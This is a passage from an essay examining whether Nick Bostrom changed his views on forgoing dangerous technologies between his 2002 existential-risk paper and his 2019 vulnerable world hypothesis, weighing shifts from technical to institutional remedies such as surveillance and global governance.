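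Some of Bostrom's older concerns appear in an interview with the Swiss news site Watson, *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*. He said AI was developing in some ways more favourably than people might have feared, because gradual progress made it easier to take superintelligence seriously, while a sudden breakthrough would have left much less time to prepare. He also thought the present political situation was better for developing superintelligence than the world wars or the Cold War would have been. As in 2019, he cared about the circumstances in which a technology arrives. But he named totalitarian surveillance among the harmful uses of AI that people must prevent, a danger he had given much less attention in 2002.

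### Did he change his mind?

There are three plausible ways to read this history:

1. Bostrom changed his mind about whether people can forgo dangerous technologies.
2. He kept his view of the problem but replaced a technical remedy with a political one.
3. He held the same view throughout and only made its conditions explicit.

Bostrom's clearest change of advice concerns superintelligence, which he had once wanted people to hurry towards. He did not clearly change his mind about whether dangerous technologies can be forgone, because he did not describe a ban that he expected to fail in 2002 and to succeed in 2019 under the same conditions. The main evidence for such a change is his 2019 advice to give up particular lines of research, along with his wish that uranium enrichment could become harder and his remark about forgoing the bomb permanently. But he already wanted to delay biological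 weapons as long as possible in 2002, and he did not predict in 2019 that targeted restraint would last. He wrote that it can help to "buy a little time" even if all bad technologies are bound to arrive eventually. He neither repeated nor withdrew his earlier claim about technologies with large commercial potential.

There is better evidence that Bostrom changed his proposed remedy. In 2019 he wrote that differential technological development could not by itself solve vulnerabilities that persist for a long time, and that fundamental changes in policing and governance might be the only general protection. However, the 2002 paper already included inspections, treaties, military force and, in the appendix, a singleton, and the High-tech Panopticon of 2019 is a technical system as well as a political one, so he did not simply move from technology to politics.

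Between 2002 and 2019, Bostrom moved from relying on technology for lasting protection to relying on institutions. In his 2002 proposal, countries would control assemblers until engineers had built a defence. In the 2019 paper, slowing a dangerous technology could give governments time to build the institutions needed.

If Bostrom only made explicit the conditions behind his earlier doubts, he could doubt bans in 2002 and describe a way to enforce them in 2019 without contradicting himself. If bans fail because there are many independent powers and little surveillance, then stronger global governance and more surveillance should make bans more reliable. The biography on Bostrom's website lists both existential risk and the vulnerable world hypothesis among the ideas he pioneered, so he evidently doesn't regard the newer idea as a replacement.

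Bostrom's 2019 arguments for permanent institutions and early surveillance do not follow from his 2002 paper. Someone could accept everything in that paper and still reject permanent institutions, for instance because they expect a defence against every weapon to arrive in time. They could also agree that governments should control a known danger but deny that governments should build a surveillance system before anyone has found a danger. Bostrom added arguments on both points in 2019.

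The evidence therefore suggests that Bostrom changed his remedy, based on conditions he had already mentioned in 2002. He consistently wanted to control how technologies were used. In 2002 he proposed limiting the uses of assemblers, and said that countries need not ban them. In 2019 he wanted institutions that could stop anyone from using a black ball destructively, so that scientists could safely carry on inventing. He did want some research to stop, but neither plan depended on the world giving up a valuable invention for good.
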